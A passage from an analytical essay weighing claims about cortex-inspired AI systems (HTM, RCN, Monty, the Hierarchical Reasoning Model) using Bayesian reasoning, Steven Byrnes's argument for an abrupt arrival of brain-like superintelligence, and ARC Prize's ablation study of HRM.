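with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Here, success means a competitive system with general capability. The two HTMs, RCN and Monty give no successes in four attempts, so the rule gives 1/6, or about 17%. This counts Monty as a failure, which is harsh on a project that is still running.

Four is probably too many attempts to count, because the rule assumes they are independent. Hawkins's ideas were behind both HTMs and Monty, and George designed the first HTM as well as RCN. All four systems started from Mountcastle's hypothesis, and none could trace a final error back through all its parts. If they failed for the same reason, the later failures add little evidence to the first. Counting the work of Hawkins and of George as one attempt each gives no successes in two attempts, and a 1/4 chance that the next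 will succeed.

Both answers depend heavily on the starting assumption. Before any attempts, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/2, which is far too high for a start-up that wants to build general machine intelligence. If we instead start with a lower chance of 1 in m, one standard version of the rule gives 1 in (m + n) after n failures.

| Chance before any attempts | After two failures | After four failures |
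|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 24 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 104 |

Someone who already thought each attempt had a 5% chance of success has hardly any reason to change their mind after four failures. At that rate, four attempts would all fail 81% of the time. They would all fail 96% of the time if each had a 1% chance, but only 6% of the time if each had a 50% chance. The record is therefore good evidence against the confidence Hawkins expressed in his 2004 interview, but an investor can't use it to tell whether Flourish's chance of success is 5% or 1%.

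The estimate also depends on which cases are counted. It would fall if every obscure cortex-inspired program were added, and rise if all systems that borrowed from the brain were included, because convolutional networks would then count as a partial success. The record also applies less to a company that changes what the earlier ones had in common. If Flourish finds a plausible way for the cortex to do credit assignment, it should have a better chance than another system without one.

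### Why a narrow win changes little

New claims usually come with a good result on some task. Bayes' rule says how much such a result should change the odds that the claim is right:

P(right | win)/P(wrong | win) = [P(right)/P(wrong)] × [P(win | right)/P(win | wrong)].

"Right" means that the company's principle would lead to general capability. The last factor compares how often right and wrong theories produce a win of this kind. A win is strong evidence only if wrong theories rarely produce one.

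All four systems had some narrow success, and none has led to general capability. With four wins in four cases, Laplace's rule gives a wrong theory a 5/6 chance of producing such a win, so P(win | wrong) = 5/6. Suppose, for illustration only, that a right theory would produce one 90% of the time. The last factor is then 0.9 ÷ (5/6) = 1.08. Starting from the 1/6 above, this raises the odds from 0.2 to 0.216 and the probability from about 17% to about 18%.

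Some results should change the odds much more. Of the four cases, only the first HTM had its best result on a test that an outsider chose, which gives 2/6. No system matched the best methods on several unrelated tasks without redesign. Four cases are too few to show how rarely a wrong theory would do so, so the last row of the table assumes 1 in 50.

| Result | If the theory is right | If it is wrong | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
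|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good score on some narrow task | 90% | 83% | 1.08 | 18% |
| A good score on a task an outsider chose | 90% | 33% | 2.7 | 35% |
| Matching the best methods on several unrelated outside tasks, without redesign | 90% | 2% | 45 | 90% |

The exact percentages aren't very meaningful because they depend on the starting probability. Laplace's 1/6 is generous, and starting from 1 in 100 would give only about 31% even after the result in the last row. But the comparison between the rows doesn't depend on the starting point.

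A system based on a wrong theory can easily do well on a narrow task, because its developers can try many tasks and publicise the best result. If a system has a 10% chance of looking good on any one task, and its developers try twenty, the chance of at least one good result is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. They needn't be dishonest to do this, since developers naturally look for tasks that suit their system. Built-in knowledge can make a system very good at such tasks, as it did for RCN with letters.

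### The argument for an abrupt arrival

All of this assumes that a correct theory would work well on some tasks before it worked well on all of them. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that it might not. Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, hopes that nobody finds the cortical algorithm until someone knows how to control the result. He expects that finding it would lead within two years to superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

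Byrnes shares Hawkins's premise that the cortex runs a single algorithm. He thinks this algorithm begins in a random state and is the main source of human intelligence. He argues that it must be fairly simple, since the instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome, and very general, since people developed farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He says there are dozens of existing theories of the cortex, that they disagree, and that the simulations based on them are "unimpressive toy models". He thinks a correct and complete theory, together with parts such as the thalamus and basal ganglia, would give a program that could do what people do.

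Byrnes believes that language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, and that for the same reason they will struggle to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to make such a program as good as a skilled person, but very little more to make it far better.

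Byrnes can think of no obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also stop a brain-like system from doing useful intellectual work. Both need language and the ability to figure out unfamiliar things. He therefore expects almost all the research to come before the system does anything that language models can't already do, and few people to pay attention to it until then. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

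He also expects the training to take little computing power, perhaps no more than a single gaming GPU. He thinks that once researchers understood the algorithm in outline, they could fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. In July 2026 he added a reply to people who point to the long series of small improvements behind language models. He thinks those improvements came largely from the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. He thinks the new kind of AI is "probably 5–25 years" away but says nobody knows.

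### The reply from the track record

Byrnes concedes that his scenario is unusual, because technologies that could make enormous profits rarely have a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made many years earlier. He offers exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved question in mathematics that might have an elegant proof. The exceptions show that such a breakthrough can happen, but not that it is likely in any particular case.

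The cortical projects give further reasons for doubt. Hawkins thought in 2004 that mostly practical engineering remained, and he was wrong by decades at least. Byrnes is more modest about when the algorithm will arrive, but his 30 person-years is an estimate of the work between two milestones that nobody has reached. Experience with earlier stages of the research is a poor basis for such an estimate, and it suggests that people tend to underestimate the work.

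Partial ideas from the cortex have also been useful on their own. Sparse activity saved computation in ordinary deep networks, and George's generative model read distorted letters. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects early versions of a better algorithm to be useful too. The first version would be weak and inefficient, so researchers would run it on a large cluster, and they would probably combine it with language models. The commenter expects a system that automates much of AI research to appear on big computers more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The commenter adds that the core of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to current systems took years of research.

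The same commenter questions the AlphaZero comparison. Programs took many years to go from decent to unbeatable at chess and Go. Even for AlphaZero, the commenter estimates that ten times more computation improved play by two to four standard deviations on the human scale. At that rate, going from a skilled player, at 2 standard deviations above the middle, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5, would take 10^(5.5/4) to 10^(5.5/2) times more computation, or roughly 24 to 560 times (the commenter gives 30 to 300). That is a real obstacle for a system that already fills a data centre, but it would be a minor one if Byrnes were right about the gaming GPU, because an AI company could easily buy 560 of them. The disagreement about speed therefore depends a lot on how efficient the first working version would be, which nobody knows.

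One step in Byrnes's argument has also become weaker since he wrote it, because language models now solve research-level mathematics problems. That is hard to reconcile with a firm limit at existing human knowledge. He could reply that mathematics is a special case because a program can check the answers, and that no model has met his test of founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

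### When one piece is missing

Byrnes's best answer to the track record is that an incomplete algorithm may be able to do very little. If a system needs every essential part before it can do serious intellectual work, he would expect HTM and RCN to be weak. Their weakness would then be no guide to whether their designers had found one part out of ten or nine.

Readers of his post objected that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful or at least harmless, so the parts should do something useful on their own. Another reader answered that engineers don't have to copy the parts in the order evolution added them. People developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

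The four systems give this some support. Both HTMs and RCN included a plausible account of how the cortex represents things, but not of how it learns from its mistakes. If credit assignment was the missing piece, adding it might have improved every part of the system at once. Deep learning is a partial precedent, because its central method existed for decades before it produced impressive results. But even after the breakthrough of 2012, deep networks needed about ten years and a large industry to become broadly capable. Byrnes attributes some of that time to building data centres and training experts, steps he thinks a cheaper kind of AI could skip.

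Anyone can use the missing-piece argument, since even the designers of a hopeless system can say that it lacks only one component. If a correct but incomplete theory does as badly on narrow tasks as a wrong one, scores on those tasks are weak evidence about which one a company has. A company that uses the argument to explain bad scores therefore can't treat good scores as much support for its theory either.

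Brain measurements could also separate the two views, because a theory's parts should predict them even while the software is unimpressive. If a company predicted how particular synapses would change as an animal learned, and other laboratories then found those changes, that would be evidence for its theory. Flourish's lab could produce such predictions, which would be more useful at this stage than a benchmark score.

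Mice could provide another test. Their cortex has the same general layout as the human one, so an engineer who had copied the algorithm correctly should be able to build a small version that learned as flexibly as a mouse. It would learn to find its way around new places and handle new objects without being redesigned for each task. Researchers would notice such a system even if it had little commercial value. If one appeared several years before any human-level version, the human-level version would arrive less abruptly than Byrnes expects. It would favour his view if no such system appeared until a single change improved performance on many unrelated tasks.

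Researchers can also look at how a system's scores change as it gets more data and computation. A weak system that keeps improving without redesign deserves more attention than a strong one that has stopped improving. On the gradual view, scores should rise more steeply with each successive version, whereas on Byrnes's view they should stay nearly flat until researchers add the missing piece.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

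Outsiders can test a new claim quickly if the developers release their code. One example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, presented in June 2025. It has two connected modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, modelled on parts of the brain that work at different speeds. This resembles the hierarchy in *On Intelligence*, but HRM is a deep network and learns as other deep networks do.

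The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM reportedly solved 41% of the public test puzzles with 27 million parameters (adjustable weights), very few by current standards. In its conclusion, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) credits "hierarchical structure and multi-timescale processing", says the system "effectively solves" such problems after training on 1,000 examples, and describes it as a step towards a framework for universal computation. Posts about it on X drew more than 4 million views.

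ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on puzzles that Sapient had not seen. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of them, and 2% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model, but did not consider the second meaningful progress. It thought the fall from 41% to 32% was a little large, but not a sign that HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles, because that could have cut the score to 10% or less.

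The researchers then used ablation to find out where the score came from. They replaced HRM's two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Even without tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

Other parts of the system mattered much more. HRM feeds its answer back into itself and tries to improve it, up to 16 times. Allowing one round of improvement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight rounds doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A model trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without them, even when both had only one attempt at each test puzzle.

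HRM trained on 960 puzzles, including the worked examples, but not the answers, from the 400 puzzles on which Wang and colleagues tested it. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone, it still scored 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from learning the particular puzzles it would face, and the others helped only a little. HRM identified each puzzle by a code number it had seen in training, so it couldn't attempt a new puzzle without more training. The figure of 1,000 examples also left out the rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of each puzzle. There were up to 1,000 of these per puzzle, so HRM could train on nearly a million, though ARC Prize found that 300 per puzzle would have been enough.

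This directly measures a quantity that was only a guess in the Bayesian calculation. If a system does nearly as well without the principle its designers credit, a high score is almost as likely when the principle is wrong as when it is right. Someone who wants to solve puzzles can still use the system, but its score is very weak evidence about whether the brain's hierarchy helped.

ARC Prize was not completely neutral, since the researcher who led its analysis works at Ndea, a company that ARC Prize's founders set up to pursue a different approach to AI. But it published its code, and later work supports its main finding. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared HRM with other networks on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2. Networks that processed a problem repeatedly did better than those that processed it once, but a network with a single repeated module did about as well as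 HRM. The study also found that some facts about a puzzle could be read from HRM's internal activity, but removing the corresponding signals had no more effect than removing random ones. The transistors that seemed "tuned" to brightness in Jonas and Kording's work were misleading in much the same way.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller successor to HRM, is even clearer evidence that repetition matters more than hierarchy. It replaces HRM's two modules with one small network applied repeatedly. It has about 7 million parameters, a quarter as many as HRM, and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, which gave it first place in its 2025 paper awards. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise describes repetition, rather than hierarchy, as the probable source of most of HRM's gains.

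Researchers have been just as suspicious of the successor, the Tiny Recursive Model. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined the released model because it was unclear how much of its score came from the design, from extra computation during the test, or from built-in assumptions about the puzzles. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of such models, cites their analysis as one of several warnings about how much a score can be affected by altered copies of puzzles, code numbers assigned to puzzles, and majority voting over many attempts.

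The outside check of HRM appeared within months, while the one of Numenta's taxi result took about five years to appear. ARC Prize could check HRM quickly because Sapient had released its code, the benchmark already had hidden puzzles, and each run cost less than $210. ARC Prize also tested the component in the headline, which checking only the score would have missed.

### Questions for the next claim

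The earlier cases suggest some questions to ask when a company next says it has learned the cortex's secret.

- Has the company found something, or is it looking? Vicarious said in 2013 that its result had required it to understand how the brain solves the problem. Flourish has so far promised a search.
- Who chose the test, and how many others did the developers try? Numenta designed its own anomaly benchmark, and many of its examples turned out to be trivial.
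- Did anyone work hard to make the competing method succeed? Numenta's LSTM matched HTM on the taxi data until Struye and Latré set it up properly.
- What happens when someone removes the brain-inspired part? The second HTM forecast taxi demand better without its temporal memory, and HRM lost only about 5 points without its hierarchy.
- How much did people build in? RCN began with rules about contours, and Monty with formulas for rotating objects.
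- Does the system keep improving as it gets more data? The first HTM led with 100 handwritten digits and trailed with 1,000.
- How does a mistake in the final answer change the earliest stage of processing? In the second HTM it didn't, so a person had to redesign the encoder.
- What result, by what date, would persuade the company that it was wrong? Hawkins's deadlines passed in 2014 and 2019, and neither led him to give up the theory.
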